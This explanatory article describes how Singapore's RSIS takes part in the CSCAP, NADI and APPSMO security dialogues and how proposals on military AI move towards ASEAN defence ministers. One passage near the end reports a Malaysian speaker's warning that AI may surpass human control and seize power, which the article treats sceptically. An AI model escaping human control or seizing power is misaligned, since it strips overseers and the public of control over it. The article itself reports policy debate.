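# RSIS in Asia-Pacific Track II security dialogues and the discussion of military AI

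## What is RSIS, and what is a Track II security dialogue?

The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) is a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. Its staff teach and publish on security, and they help run three regional forums where soldiers, officials and scholars discuss defence. The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) consists of member committees from across the region, and RSIS coordinates Singapore's. The Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI) links defence institutes in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and RSIS is its secretariat. RSIS also runs its own forum, the Asia-Pacific Programme for Senior Military Officers (APPSMO), which meets each year for about a week. Military artificial intelligence has become a topic at all three forums, none of which can commit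 a government to anything.

### A university school close to the ministries

RSIS grew out of the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS), which Tony Tan, then Singapore's deputy prime minister and defence minister, launched on 30 July 1996. The concern at the time was how China, Japan and the United States would settle their relations after the Cold War. In *Speech by Dr Tony Tan Keng Yam* (1996), Tan wanted scholars to study what those changes meant for Singapore's security, and expected policymakers to use the results. IDSS was an autonomous institute inside the university, and began teaching a master's degree in 1998, according to RSIS's *About the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS)*. RSIS, named after Singapore's first foreign minister, opened on 1 January 2007 and took over the teaching. IDSS continued within RSIS as a research institute and is now the largest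 of its five centres.

The first director, S. R. Nathan, had headed the foreign ministry and the defence ministry's Security and Intelligence Division, a background that RSIS (2021) said made him an ideal choice. While he ran IDSS, he was also an ambassador-at-large for the foreign ministry. He gave the institute its motto, "Ponder the Improbable", and, according to RSIS's *Building the Foundations*, insisted that all its research be relevant to policy.

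The institute had public money from the start. The Singapore Totalisator Board, a state body that distributes gambling proceeds, gave S$10 million, and the government matched it. In his launch speech (RSIS, 1996), Nathan said that the institute could not have opened without the gift. Later donors to the endowment include Singapore Airlines, the ruling People's Action Party, Lee Kuan Yew, many Hindu temples and a curry restaurant. Ministries matter more for current income. *A Review of 2025* (RSIS, 2026) lists as major sources the ministries of defence, foreign affairs, home affairs, and culture, community and youth, along with the National Security Coordination Secretariat. These bodies engage RSIS "as a knowledge partner for research". The review's list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much of the budget is defence money.

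The same ministries also help govern RSIS. NTU's trustees appoint a Board of Governors, which sets the school's objectives, reviews its programmes and approves its plans and budgets. RSIS's *Board of Governors* lists fifteen members for 2025–26. Four are serving permanent secretaries, the most senior career officials in Singapore's ministries. Three of them head the defence, foreign affairs and home affairs ministries, and the fourth heads the civil service and coordinates national security and intelligence. These officials seem to hold their seats because of their jobs. One permanent secretary of defence left the board on 2 December 2019 and the next joined the same day, and the foreign ministry's seat passed from one official to the next overnight in April 2022. The other governors include business people, NTU staff and academics from Britain, the United States and Australia.

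RSIS also works closely with the government day to day. It teaches officers of the Singapore Armed Forces, and in 2025 it added a course on landpower at their command and staff college. In April 2026 the foreign minister opened its programme for national security officials and greeted the head of the civil service in the audience (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Opening Address by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*). In introducing a 2017 book of essays by its staff, RSIS described their roles as "quasi-diplomatic" and as serving Singapore's national security.

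None of this proves that ministries dictate what RSIS researchers write, since a board seat does not give a ministry editorial control. But RSIS is close enough to the government that when one of its researchers proposes something at a regional meeting, foreign listeners may reasonably wonder whether Singapore's defence ministry would object.

### Track I, Track II and speaking for oneself

Diplomats call official dealings between governments Track I. Delegates speak for their states, and their agreements can commit those states politically, if not always legally. Track II is unofficial dialogue. Scholars and officials both attend, but the officials take part as individuals, and the outcome does not commit any government. In Track 1.5, officials attend in their official capacity alongside outside experts. RSIS held a Track 1.5 conference on arms control and disruptive technologies in 2025.

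The main argument for Track II is that ideas are easier to raise unofficially. Suppose a defence official proposes, at a ministers' meeting, that neighbours notify one another before testing armed drones that select their own targets. The official's ministry must first clear the idea, every other delegation must then take a position on it, and a refusal becomes a small diplomatic event. A researcher can suggest the same idea at a workshop and lose nothing if it is rejected. If it is well received, the officials in the room learn that a formal proposal might succeed, without having to make one. RSIS made this argument when it set out the reasons for NADI, saying that people can raise informally what might be "too sensitive to be formally tabled at an official Track I meeting". It added that defence officials are short of time, and that an outside network can do some of their thinking about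 future problems.

The freedom and the weakness have one source. Since nobody is bound by the talk, nobody has to act on it.

Two conventions help participants speak freely, and people often confuse them. Attending in a "personal capacity" (CSCAP usually says "private capacity") means that a participant's words do not count as the employer's position, so a colonel can question official policy without that counting as a change in policy. Under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London home of the Royal Institute of International Affairs, participants may use the information they hear but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. A meeting can adopt either convention without the other, and the Rule applies only where the organisers invoke it. Where they do, an outsider may be able to trace an idea from a meeting to a policy document without learning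 who first suggested it.

RSIS says that officials at NADI "should participate in their personal capacities", but this is an expectation that they may not fully meet. Bodies within defence establishments hosted all four NADI meetings in 2025: an institute of Malaysia's defence ministry, the Philippines' defence college together with an office of its armed forces, a Thai military studies centre, and an institute of Brunei's defence ministry. People who work in such places remain aware of who employs them. The talks are unofficial because they are not binding, even though the participants are not independent of their governments. Their government ties also have an advantage, because the people who hear a proposal may later brief a minister on it.

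### How a proposal reaches ASEAN's defence ministers

The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM), which first met in Kuala Lumpur in May 2006, is at the top of the official side. ASEAN (2026) describes it as the association's highest "defence consultative and cooperative mechanism". It is not an alliance and commands no forces, but it produces declarations, guidelines, exercises, and shared bodies such as a cybersecurity centre in Singapore.

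Officials review proposals before they reach the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM). In the ADMM's founding paper, ASEAN (2006) gave the ASEAN Defence Senior Officials' Meeting (ADSOM) the task of preparing the ministers' agenda. Under a later paper on dealings with outside partners (ASEAN, 2021), ADSOM's working group deliberates and sends its recommendations to ADSOM, which passes them to the ministers for endorsement. In June 2026, with the Philippines in the chair, the working group was reviewing the joint declaration that ministers were to adopt later that year (Bernama, *Philippines Finalises Asean 2026 Defence Initiatives*, 2026).

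NADI's work enters this process at the level of officials. Each NADI meeting ends with a chairman's report, an agreed record that includes recommendations to the ADMM. For example, when ADSOM met in Kuala Lumpur in February 2015, it heard a report on a NADI meeting straight after the results from its own working group, according to the Vietnamese outlet DTiNews. Officials can hear a report without adopting its recommendations. For a recommendation to be adopted, a government has to like it enough to propose it itself.

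ADSOM is probably the most important stage. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, judges that senior officials settle most decisions there, before ministers meet. The numbers from 2025 fit that view. The Sun's *ASEAN proposes 10 new defence initiatives to bolster regional security* reports that ADSOM put forward ten new initiatives that year, and by November the ministers had endorsed a record twenty over the year, according to Malay Mail (2025). Proposals that reach the ministers have usually been agreed already. Those that fail tend to do so in lower-level meetings that leave little public record, so it is hard to show whether a Track II paper had any influence.

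ASEAN decides by consensus rather than by vote, so one member's firm objection can stop a proposal or send it back for softer wording. It also moves, in the words of its documents, "at a pace comfortable to all". The ADMM-Plus, the ministers' forum with outside powers, developed slowly. ASEAN's *2007 ADMM Plus Concept Paper* (2007) set out principles for the forum but no date. It first met on 12 October 2010 (a date given in IDSA's *The 12th ADMM-Plus Meeting*), with Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States as partners. The ministers then chose to consolidate before admitting anyone else, and in 2025 the partners were still those eight. Anyone seeking ASEAN agreement on something as contested as autonomous weapons has to allow for this slow pace, and for the tendency of consensus to produce voluntary measures that the most reluctant member can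 accept.

The ADMM-Plus sits alongside the ADMM and has its own senior officials' meeting, ADSOM-Plus. Its practical work happens in Experts' Working Groups, each of which brings together militaries from ASEAN and partner countries to plan activities and exercises on one subject over a three-year cycle. Bernama's *Malaysia Hosts Back-to-Back ASEAN Defence Senior Officials' Meetings* (2025) lists seven groups for 2024–2027: maritime security, disaster relief, counter-terrorism, military medicine, peacekeeping, mine clearance and cyber security. None is dedicated to AI. Radyo Pilipinas' *ADSOM-Plus Working Group Reviews Progress on Defense Initiatives* (2026) reports that officials meeting in June 2026 discussed who would co-chair the groups in the 2027–2030 cycle.

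Under ASEAN's rules, its members must consider every new ADMM-Plus proposal before officials from the partner countries take it up. So even if the United States or China wants to discuss military AI there, the ASEAN states decide whether it goes on the agenda.

### What military AI covers, and why it worries the region

Military AI means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. Much of it is routine, such as predicting when an engine will need parts or sorting satellite images. Decision-support systems are closer to combat and suggest targets or courses of action to a commander. Autonomous weapons go furthest, selecting and attacking targets without a further human order. A rule that makes sense for autonomous weapons may be pointless for engine maintenance, so a proposal about "military AI" needs to specify which uses it covers.

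Speed was the main worry at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual defence summit in Singapore. According to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*, the Pakistani general Nauman Zakria argued that AI shortens the cycle of observing, deciding and acting until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough". The Dutch chief of defence, Onno Eichelsheim, called AI a huge risk in escalation and said armed forces were already using it. Ukraine uses it to anticipate Russian attacks, and the United States used it to sift data for strikes on Iran.

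Speed leads to escalation in a fairly mechanical way. One side's system reports an incoming attack and recommends a response, and the commander acts after only seconds to judge whether the report is true. The other side's system registers that action as an attack, and its commander also has only seconds to judge. Those examples come from wars elsewhere, but the sequence is easy to imagine in Southeast Asia, where rival claimants' ships and aircraft meet at close quarters in the South China Sea.

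The remaining worries concern who owns the technology. ASEAN's armed forces are very unequal. Singapore created a separate service for digital and intelligence work in 2022, while poorer neighbours have few engineers to spare for testing an AI system before they field it. Most will buy from abroad. A buyer may be unable to inspect how a foreign targeting system was trained, may need the supplier for every update, and may find in a crisis that the supplier's government wants a say in how the system is used. Smaller states therefore have reason to want common rules, but also to be wary of any that would keep them in their present position.

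### The three forums compared

The forums differ most in their intended audiences. RSIS describes CSCAP as making recommendations to various inter-governmental bodies, while NADI specifically addresses ASEAN's defence officials. APPSMO is for the officers who attend, and is meant to help them get to know one another.

| Forum | Who attends | What RSIS does | What comes out | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
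| CSCAP | Scholars, officials and others in a private capacity; the 21 members include China, the United States and both Koreas | Coordinates the secretariat of Singapore's committee; joins and co-chairs study groups | Study-group reports and memoranda with policy recommendations | Inter-governmental bodies |
| NADI | Researchers and defence officials from ASEAN countries, in a personal capacity | Acts as secretariat; keeps the website and its archive of reports; sends its own researchers | Chairman's reports with recommendations | ADSOM and the ADMM |
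| APPSMO | Senior officers from the Asia-Pacific and beyond | Organises and hosts the programme | Personal contacts and shared professional knowledge | The officers who attend |

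## What does RSIS do in CSCAP and in its programme for senior officers, and how did AI reach them?

Research institutes around the region set up CSCAP in 1992 and 1993, before RSIS existed. S. R. Nathan became co-chair of its Singapore committee in November 1996, a few months after IDSS opened. APPSMO was Nathan's idea and dates from 1999. AI reached both forums indirectly. CSCAP groups discussed it while studying other subjects, such as undersea cables, and invited speakers raised it at APPSMO.

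### How CSCAP works

Under CSCAP's charter, an institute represents its country by forming a member committee, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *CSCAP Structure*. China and Vietnam joined in December 1996 and Laos in May 2018. Taiwan has no committee, but its experts may join working groups as individual observers, which would be difficult at a meeting of ministers. In December 2025, at a study group in Hanoi with a Chinese speaker on the programme, Chyungly Lee explained how Taiwan's cables are protected and who owns a stake in Chunghwa Telecom. The proceedings (CSCAP, 2026) list Lee without a member committee and refer to the government in Taipei as "the authority".

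CSCAP's steering committee meets twice a year under two co-chairs, one from an ASEAN committee and one from outside ASEAN, according to the CSCAP website. Every two years a general conference brings together about 250 senior officials and security experts. Singapore's committee hosted the first, in December 1997.

Most of the work happens in study groups, which several committees often lead together. According to CSCAP's *Study Groups*, a group generally meets twice a year, reports on each meeting, and ends its term by writing a memorandum of practical proposals for governments. One main audience is the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF), an official body in which senior foreign-ministry and defence officials from across the Asia-Pacific discuss security. One example is the group on women, peace and security, which Pacific Forum, acting as the US committee, helped to launch. Pacific Forum's *Focus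 Areas* names Indonesia and New Zealand as the group's co-chairs. The group held its fourth and last meeting in Honolulu, and its proposals became number 35 in CSCAP's *Memoranda*.

Kwa Chong Guan, co-chair of the Singapore committee, told the Hanoi meeting about a study group on undersea fibre-optic cables that CSCAP Singapore organised in 2014. The group issued a memorandum that year, which drew no further interest from ASEAN or the ARF until 2024. By then Nord Stream had been sabotaged and cables in the Red Sea had been cut. Kwa mentioned both events, and they probably did more than the memorandum to get officials' attention.

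### What RSIS does in it

RSIS coordinates the Singapore committee's secretariat, and most of the committee's leaders have had ties to the school, so the two are hard to separate in practice. Nathan's first co-chair was Kwa. Khong Yuen Foong succeeded Nathan in 1999, Barry Desker served from 2000 to 2014, and Ong Keng Yong has held the post since November 2014, alongside Kwa. Ong is also RSIS's executive deputy chairman and the director of IDSS, and Kwa is a senior fellow at the school.

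RSIS says the committee has joined study groups on subjects from energy security to nuclear non-proliferation. The committee has also taken a lead on technology. According to RSIS's *CSCAP Study Group Meeting on International Law and Cyberspace* (2019), it hosted the first meeting of a study group on that subject in February 2019, and the head of RSIS's Centre of Excellence for National Security spoke there. The group's work resulted in Memorandum No. 34.

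A more recent group, on biosecurity and health security, shows how such work starts. RSIS's Centre for Non-Traditional Security Studies, representing CSCAP Singapore, hosted the first meeting on 10 and 11 March 2025 with the Asia Centre for Health Security. Mely Caballero-Anthony, who heads the RSIS centre, co-chaired it with Angela Woodward of CSCAP New Zealand and Akiyama Nobumasa of CSCAP Japan. According to RSIS's *CSCAP Study Group Meeting on Biosecurity and Health Security* (2025), the participants came from security, public health, universities and the biotechnology industry. They began by identifying threats, then discussed pandemic preparedness and the risks of emerging technologies. They also examined the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and discussed how states could verify compliance and reassure one another that they were complying.

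At the meeting, RSIS presented its new study on biosecurity in Southeast Asia, which participants used to consider what the group should take up next. As host, RSIS can influence the group's work by choosing who comes and by providing research as a starting point, but it can't decide what the other committees will accept.

### AI in CSCAP's meetings and publications

CSCAP has no study group on AI. The five active groups it listed in September 2026 covered biosecurity, non-proliferation and disarmament, the Mekong, digital infrastructure, and the situation in Myanmar. There is also no record of an earlier AI group led by RSIS.

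AI has come up in or close to some of these groups. RSIS's account of the biosecurity meeting mentions "emerging technologies" without naming AI. But Caballero-Anthony, a co-chair of the group, wrote that year with two colleagues about transparency where AI and biotechnology overlap, in an article for RSIS's *Year in Review 2025* (2025).

The digital infrastructure group has discussed AI at more length. The Singapore and Vietnam committees co-chaired its first meeting, in Singapore in October 2024, with support from RSIS's Centre of Excellence for National Security. The more than 40 participants, including officials from Singapore's foreign and defence ministries, concentrated on undersea cables, according to RSIS's *The Safety and Security of Digital Infrastructure* (2024). The South Korean committee joined as a co-chair for the second meeting, in Hanoi in December 2025, where one of the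 four sessions covered emerging technologies. Shashidhar T. K., from the Indian committee, described criminals using AI to write malware that keeps changing its own code and to produce fake videos in bulk. Farlina Said, from the Malaysian committee, argued that defenders would need AI assistants to keep up with automated attacks.

One participant then asked whether ASEAN could go beyond voluntary guidelines and sign a binding agreement on AI. Someone suggested amending existing treaties on mutual assistance in criminal investigations to cover AI explicitly, which would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty. Others pointed out that developing countries in ASEAN look to AI for growth and may refuse any treaty that could slow it down.

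Another participant wanted a promise never to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, modelled on the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Southeast Asia. The reply was that states already have such norms, from a United Nations expert group and from ASEAN itself, but lack the will to keep them. Such a promise would also be harder to verify than a nuclear ban, because inspectors can look for a warhead, but it may be impossible to show whether a cyberattacker used AI.

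CSCAP did not say who made these remarks, so they cannot be attributed to RSIS. They concerned crime and cyber security more than weapons, and they may not be taken further. The memorandum that participants proposed was to deal with undersea infrastructure and include at least three recommendations for ASEAN senior officials and the ARF. Participants leaned towards adding power cables and energy grids in the group's next phase.

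CSCAP's annual *Regional Security Outlook* has increased its coverage of AI. One paper in the 2025 edition, *Strategic Alignment or Sovereign AI?* (CSCAP, 2025), covers the AI race and the choices it forces on the region. It opens with the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where China signed the final statement and the United States and Britain declined to. Two of the six articles in the 2026 edition are about AI. Mark Bryan Manantan, of La Trobe University in Australia, writes on online scams, and Umi Ariga, of the Japan Institute of International Affairs, writes on armed forces in Northeast Asia.

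Ariga's article in the CSCAP (2026) volume begins with a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula. Sensors on the ground and in space detect it, software combines their data, and military networks carry the warning to a person. Each stage saves time but gives an intruder another place to interfere. Ariga shares the worry about speed that generals raised at the Shangri-La Dialogue, and adds two others. The first is that if the data look odd, commanders may not be able to tell a fault from an attack. The second is that trouble can spread from one kind of system to another. Somebody who breaks into a satellite ground station, for example, may disrupt missile warning, so that a cyber incident leaves commanders unsure whether missiles are on their way.

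Ariga concedes that there is still a gap between how AI systems perform in demonstrations and in battle. But in a crisis, what each side expects of the other's systems can matter as much as what those systems can do. The article's remedies are modest and leave new treaties for later. Ariga would have mid-level defence and intelligence officials meet regularly, regardless of how well their leaders get along, and agree on how to consult when a cyber or space incident affects strategic systems.

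Ariga's proposal builds largely on existing cooperation between the United States, Japan and South Korea. Those three can rehearse a crisis among themselves, but the dangerous misreading would be between one of them and China or North Korea. Both China and North Korea have CSCAP committees, so a CSCAP study group might be a better place to try the idea.

No contributor to the 2026 edition is from RSIS, and the articles do not represent the views of any committee. But RSIS holds its own meetings on the subject. Its *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (2026) reports on a workshop that the school's China Programme ran on 24 February 2026. So the school has the expertise to lead a CSCAP group on military AI, if other committees wanted one.

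### A summer camp for officers

APPSMO began in August 1999 as the Summer Programme, a name that RSIS's *APPSMO 2024* (2024) mentions. Nathan called it a "summer camp". He wanted senior officers from different countries to spend time together and talk about their profession.

The 2024 timetable was still a bit like a camp's. The officers arrived on a Sunday, toured the neighbourhood and had dinner. Over the next four days they attended lectures and panels, held discussions in smaller groups, and introduced themselves country by country. They also visited a disaster-relief centre and the navy museum. On the last day they received certificates and had a farewell lunch.

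The participants did not negotiate a text. RSIS published an account of the week, *25th APPSMO Asia-Pacific Programme for Senior Military Officers*, but its own rapporteurs and editor wrote it, and the participants neither reviewed nor approved it. APPSMO is for education and networking, and it has no equivalent of NADI's chairman's reports. Any policy proposals made there are those of individual speakers.

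The list of participants still matters. The 2024 programme drew 43 officers and defence planners from 21 countries. Ten were from Singapore, including the deputy commander of its drone command and the head of its digital and intelligence training. Thailand sent the director of its defence ministry's ASEAN security division, and Malaysia sent an official from the defence ministry unit that deals with ASEAN. People in such jobs may well handle an AI proposal when it reaches their ministry. The United States sent two colonels from its forces in Korea. China sent no officers, although two of the speakers were Chinese.

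AI came up throughout the week. Colonel Alan Tan, of Singapore's defence ministry, said its use raised problems of control. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel now at Tsinghua University, doubted American proposals for "guardrails" between the United States and China. But he wanted the two countries to build trust over AI, cyberspace and space, and cited Cold War nuclear arms control as a precedent. Yose Rizal Damuri, an Indonesian economist, warned that the lack of international norms for AI made technological warfare more likely.

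The panel on technology had two speakers. Chris Leck, a chief technology officer in the Singapore prime minister's office, talked mostly about space and quantum technology. He accepted that governments have reasons to protect their research, but argued that restricting trade, talent and scientific cooperation slows the inventions everyone needs for problems such as climate change. Zeng Jinghan, a professor at Lancaster University in Britain, focused on how the same rivalry affects military AI.

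### Zeng's "AI security dilemma"

Zeng called AI the third military revolution, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. The argument applies an old idea in international relations, the security dilemma, in which two countries that mistrust each other both arm for safety and both end up less safe. With AI it runs roughly like this:

1. Country A improves its AI, perhaps only for defence or for civilian use.
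2. Country B mistrusts A and treats the improvement as a threat.
3. B develops more AI of its own, or tries to hold A back.
4. A takes this as proof of hostility and speeds up.
5. Both acquire weapons that act faster, and neither can see clearly how the other's systems work, so an accident or a misunderstanding is more likely to lead to fighting.

Zeng saw this happening between the United States and China. The Biden administration, anxious about losing the race, restricted China's access to AI-related technology. China believed the United States was already ahead and felt it had to catch up. Zeng acknowledged that AI might strengthen deterrence, though it could just as well make escalation more likely.

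Five remedies followed. Governments could build confidence through communication channels, transparency agreements and centres for managing AI crises. They could develop global norms and safety standards with all relevant parties. They could sign arms control agreements that limit or ban certain AI weapons, and set rules for AI in command and control. Researchers could work on joint projects and meet in Track II dialogues. Both sides could also address their mistrust, especially the belief that one country's progress in AI must be the other's loss.

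Zeng's account of the problem is more convincing than some of the proposed solutions. If civilian AI is enough to alarm a rival, as Zeng argued, banning certain weapons would leave much of the problem in place. A ban also needs a way to verify compliance, and RSIS's summary of the talk doesn't describe one. Communication channels look more achievable, because neither side has to give up a capability to open one. Reducing mistrust would help with all the other proposals, but it is the one governments least know how to carry out.

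These proposals came from an invited speaker, not RSIS. A senior fellow of the school chaired the panel, but RSIS published the talk with a notice that the views were the speakers' own, and it did not ask the officers to endorse anything. The closest thing to an APPSMO position on AI is a line in the summary of the opening speech by Zaqy Mohamad, then Singapore's senior minister of state for defence. The line describes APPSMO as favouring "frameworks" for managing AI and other technologies responsibly, without further detail.

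Technology was less prominent a year later. The theme in October 2025 was multilateralism, and RSIS's *APPSMO 2025* (2025) mentions panels on shifts of power, economic security and the role of middle powers, but none on technology. But Choo (2025), in *Keynote Address by Minister of State Mr Desmond Choo*, told the officers that armed forces were testing AI in autonomous systems and already bringing some of it into use, and that the risk of miscalculation would grow without shared norms. He pointed to REAIM, the series of intergovernmental summits on responsible military AI, and reported that ASEAN's defence ministers had committed in February 2025 to closer cooperation on AI in defence.

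## How did AI become a subject for ASEAN's defence institutes, and what did RSIS propose?

NADI is the only one of the three forums whose members agree on recommendations for ASEAN's defence ministers. AI was one of several technologies on the agenda of a NADI workshop in 2021 and the sole subject of a NADI meeting in August 2025. RSIS sent a speaker to both. Its proposals were modest, mostly to make better use of existing ASEAN bodies, while speakers from other countries asked for new codes, centres and working groups.

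### How NADI began

RSIS organised the first NADI meeting in Singapore on 22 and 23 August 2007. Barry Desker, then the school's dean, gave the opening address. According to RSIS's *Inaugural NADI Meeting 2007*, the delegates came from think tanks and defence-ministry institutions. They agreed to form a permanent network, with RSIS as its secretariat. The host would rotate in alphabetical order, matching the country hosting the ADMM.

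The ADMM was itself only fifteen months old. The delegates asked the ministers to endorse the network and sent their report to ADSOM, which considered it that October. The senior officials thought NADI could supply "fresh ideas" and put its report on their formal agenda.

### From a presentation to an agreed text

At a NADI meeting, each country's institute gives a presentation. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each have two institutes in the network and often give two. The 2025 annual meeting had 43 delegates from 13 institutions, according to *Closing Ceremony of the Annual General Meeting* (2025) by Malaysia's Ministry of Defence. Most speakers end with recommendations for the ADMM. After a discussion, the delegates review and endorse a draft chairman's report. The chairman, who usually heads the host institute, then sends it to ADSOM for the ministers to consider.

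The chairman's report lists recommendations under each speaker's name, followed by those the whole meeting agreed on. Readers can compare the two, but they can't see who suggested or objected to a phrase, because RSIS posts only the final report, the agenda and the programme.

The agreed list can be much milder than what a speaker asked for. At the 2025 annual meeting, Arielle Ann Nicole Lopez of the National Defense College of the Philippines wanted the ministers to take a collective position on regional threats, particularly China's "illegal, coercive, aggressive, and deceptive actions". The delegates kept the collective position but left out China and added a reference to the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, ASEAN's basic agreement on peaceful relations.

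### A workshop on emerging technologies, 2021

Brunei's defence institute hosted the workshop online on 29 and 30 September 2021. Participants discussed technologies ranging from drones to hypersonic weapons and quantum computing, according to NADI's *Chairman's Report* (2021).

Brigadier General Jhonny Djamaris, who headed the Indonesian armed forces' research centre, made the most ambitious proposal on AI: an ADMM-Plus Experts' Working Group to draw up general norms and, in particular, ethical rules for automated weapons. Because the ADMM-Plus includes the United States and China, both would have had seats in a standing group on military AI. Djamaris also proposed common ethical norms, such as keeping human supervision over military AI, and turning the existing working group on cyber security into a "situational awareness centre" for AI-enabled cyber threats.

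The delegates agreed to much less. They proposed using the cyber group as a forum to discuss AI-enabled cyber threats and left out the new working group. They also asked the ministers to consider "constructive discussion" of the ethical use of new military technologies, which is close to what a Thai speaker had suggested. They had acknowledged that governing these technologies was "highly sensitive" and needed more study, which may be why they proposed only discussion.

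RSIS's speaker was Eugene Tan, of its Centre of Excellence for National Security. Tan's session was partly about cyber security "in the age of AI", but the talk was about cyber threats and disinformation, and none of its recommendations specifically concerned AI. Tan argued that governments should treat cyber threats and disinformation separately because they have different targets and need different solutions. Tan also worried that a state might react disproportionately to a cyber incident as it grew more confident in handling them. To address this, Tan proposed more cyber diplomacy within ASEAN, including work on norms, international law and confidence-building measures.

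### Asking for guidelines, 2024

In September 2024 AI and cyber security took up one of the two main sessions at a meeting in Siem Reap, Cambodia. Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman, a research fellow at IDSS, spoke for Singapore there and at the later meetings described below. NADI's *Chairman's Report* (2024) on that meeting records three proposals from Faizal:

- ASEAN's defence ministers and officials should talk more with their counterparts in charge of digital policy.
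- Armed forces should exchange views on military AI in cyberspace, including with civilians and industry. They could do so through the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE), the centre in Singapore, and the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network (ACDN).
- The working group on cyber security should hold a workshop on how the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which ASEAN's digital ministers produced for civilian use, might apply to defence.

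Two other speakers went further. Erick Nielson Javier, of the Philippine defence college, wanted the ministers to start discussing regional guidelines specifically for military AI. Colonel Vu Trong Quynh, from Vietnam's defence ministry, also wanted common guidelines and revived the idea of a working group on AI.

The delegates recommended guidelines on the use of AI "in the military domain" and again left out the working group. Five months later the defence ministers adopted their joint statement on AI. RSIS had wanted NADI to think "ahead of the curve", and NADI was slightly ahead of the ministers, unless officials were already preparing the statement by then.

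RSIS hosted a meeting on conflict prevention in Singapore that November, and the agreed recommendations did not mention AI. Elizabeth Tan, the director for ASEAN in Singapore's defence ministry, told the delegates that NADI's recommendations had led to ADMM initiatives. NADI's *Chairman's Report* (2024) on the meeting gives no example in its summary of her speech.

### Chatbots and ASEAN unity, spring 2025

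The annual meeting took place in Malaysia from 28 April to 1 May 2025, on the theme of ASEAN unity. Faizal suggested some everyday uses of technology. Commercial generative AI could improve tabletop exercises, in which officers talk through an imaginary crisis, and a chatbot could help people navigate the ADMM website. Armed forces could use drones and 3D printers after a disaster, and new technology could help them monitor undersea cables and pipelines.

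Faizal explained the connection with unity in an article for RSIS a week later. Major-power rivalry pulls ASEAN's members apart, so they need a practical reason to stay together, which ASEAN can give them by being useful. *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence* (Muhammad Faizal, 2025) identifies three areas where technology could make ASEAN more useful: speaking with one voice abroad, running its own meetings and exercises, and helping members cope with emergencies. Generative AI belongs to the second area. Much of ASEAN's defence cooperation consists of workshops, seminars and tabletop exercises, so software that wrote harder crisis scenarios would improve a regular part of its work.

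The argument is stronger for some of these uses than for others. Undersea cables cross several countries' waters, so a shared system for reporting damage would give members a reason to cooperate. A better website seems unlikely to do the same. Still, none of the proposals would require a government to limit its weapons or reveal what it has, so they would be easy to try.

The agreed text in NADI's *Chairman's Report* (2025) from the annual meeting called for using emerging technologies in joint patrols, border control and exercises, including tabletop exercises, which only Faizal had mentioned. The patrol and border proposals resemble one from Malaysia's defence university. Monitoring undersea infrastructure, which only Faizal had raised, appeared in the delegates' exchange of views but not in their recommendations, and the chatbot appeared in neither.

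A Myanmar general had asked for an ASEAN code of conduct on the military use of emerging technologies. The delegates instead told the ministers to check that their existing technology policies were lawful and ethical, but four months later asked for two codes.

### A whole meeting on AI, August 2025

The Thai armed forces' Strategic Studies Center hosted the meeting in Pattaya from 26 to 29 August 2025. Nine countries took part, but Cambodia, which had attended the four earlier meetings, was absent. According to NADI's *Chairman's Report* (2025) on the meeting, the participants thought that stopping AI was "not an option". They discussed its use in Ukraine and by Israel, and the danger of relying on foreign suppliers and commercial satellites. Some worried that soldiers who relied on AI would lose the habit of thinking for themselves.

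Several speakers wanted rules for military AI. Brigadier General Tarsisius Yoga Pranoto, of the Indonesian armed forces, proposed an "ASEAN Code of Responsible Military AI" and a permanent working group under the ADMM. Ruby Alamsyah, an admiral at Indonesia's defence university, wanted a binding code of conduct that would set limits on military operations. Siti Nurnabilah, of Brunei's defence institute, had called for agreed norms on military AI in 2021 and now proposed a "Defence AI Code of Practice" that would cover oversight and incident handling as well as general principles. Senior Colonel Vu Cao Dinh of Vietnam asked for a code of AI governance with accompanying guidelines.

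Adam Leong Kok Wey, of Malaysia's National Defence University, went further than any other speaker, warning that AI "may one day surpass human control" and try to seize power. To guard against this and other threats, Leong wanted the ACDN to draw up rules for AI and its development, and to coordinate defensive and offensive operations. The delegates did recommend adding AI security to the ACDN's work, but their text mentions neither offensive operations nor an AI takeover. The ACDN is an odd choice for preventing a takeover because it has no authority over the companies, mostly outside the region, that build the most capable systems.

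Faizal made four recommendations:

1. ASEAN should use existing ADMM bodies to monitor the risks of AI, and pass their reports to the relevant departments of defence ministries.
2. Defence representatives should discuss the risks and responsible use of AI with ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance, a civilian group on the economic side of the association.
3. Armed forces should explore non-combat uses of AI, especially through the Experts' Working Groups, and use what they learn in exercises to develop confidence-building measures.
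4. Defence representatives should also talk to ASEAN's regional computer emergency response team (CERT), which deals with cyber attacks, about threats to AI systems and about AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure that armed forces depend on.

None of these proposals requires a new institution or new rules. Two of them aim to get soldiers and civilians to talk to each other, because ASEAN handles defence and AI governance in separate parts of its organisation.

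In *AI in Defence*, Muhammad Faizal (2025) gave fuller reasons on the last day of the meeting. The main example was the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Deepfake videos spread on both sides, and a government that believes a false report may misjudge what its enemy is doing. Both countries also used many drones. Drones put no pilots at risk and cost less than crewed aircraft, so leaders may order small strikes more readily, and a series of these can grow into a larger conflict. Faizal also listed loss of human control as a risk, but in a narrower sense than Leong's, namely that armed forces with too little control over their systems might misread each other.

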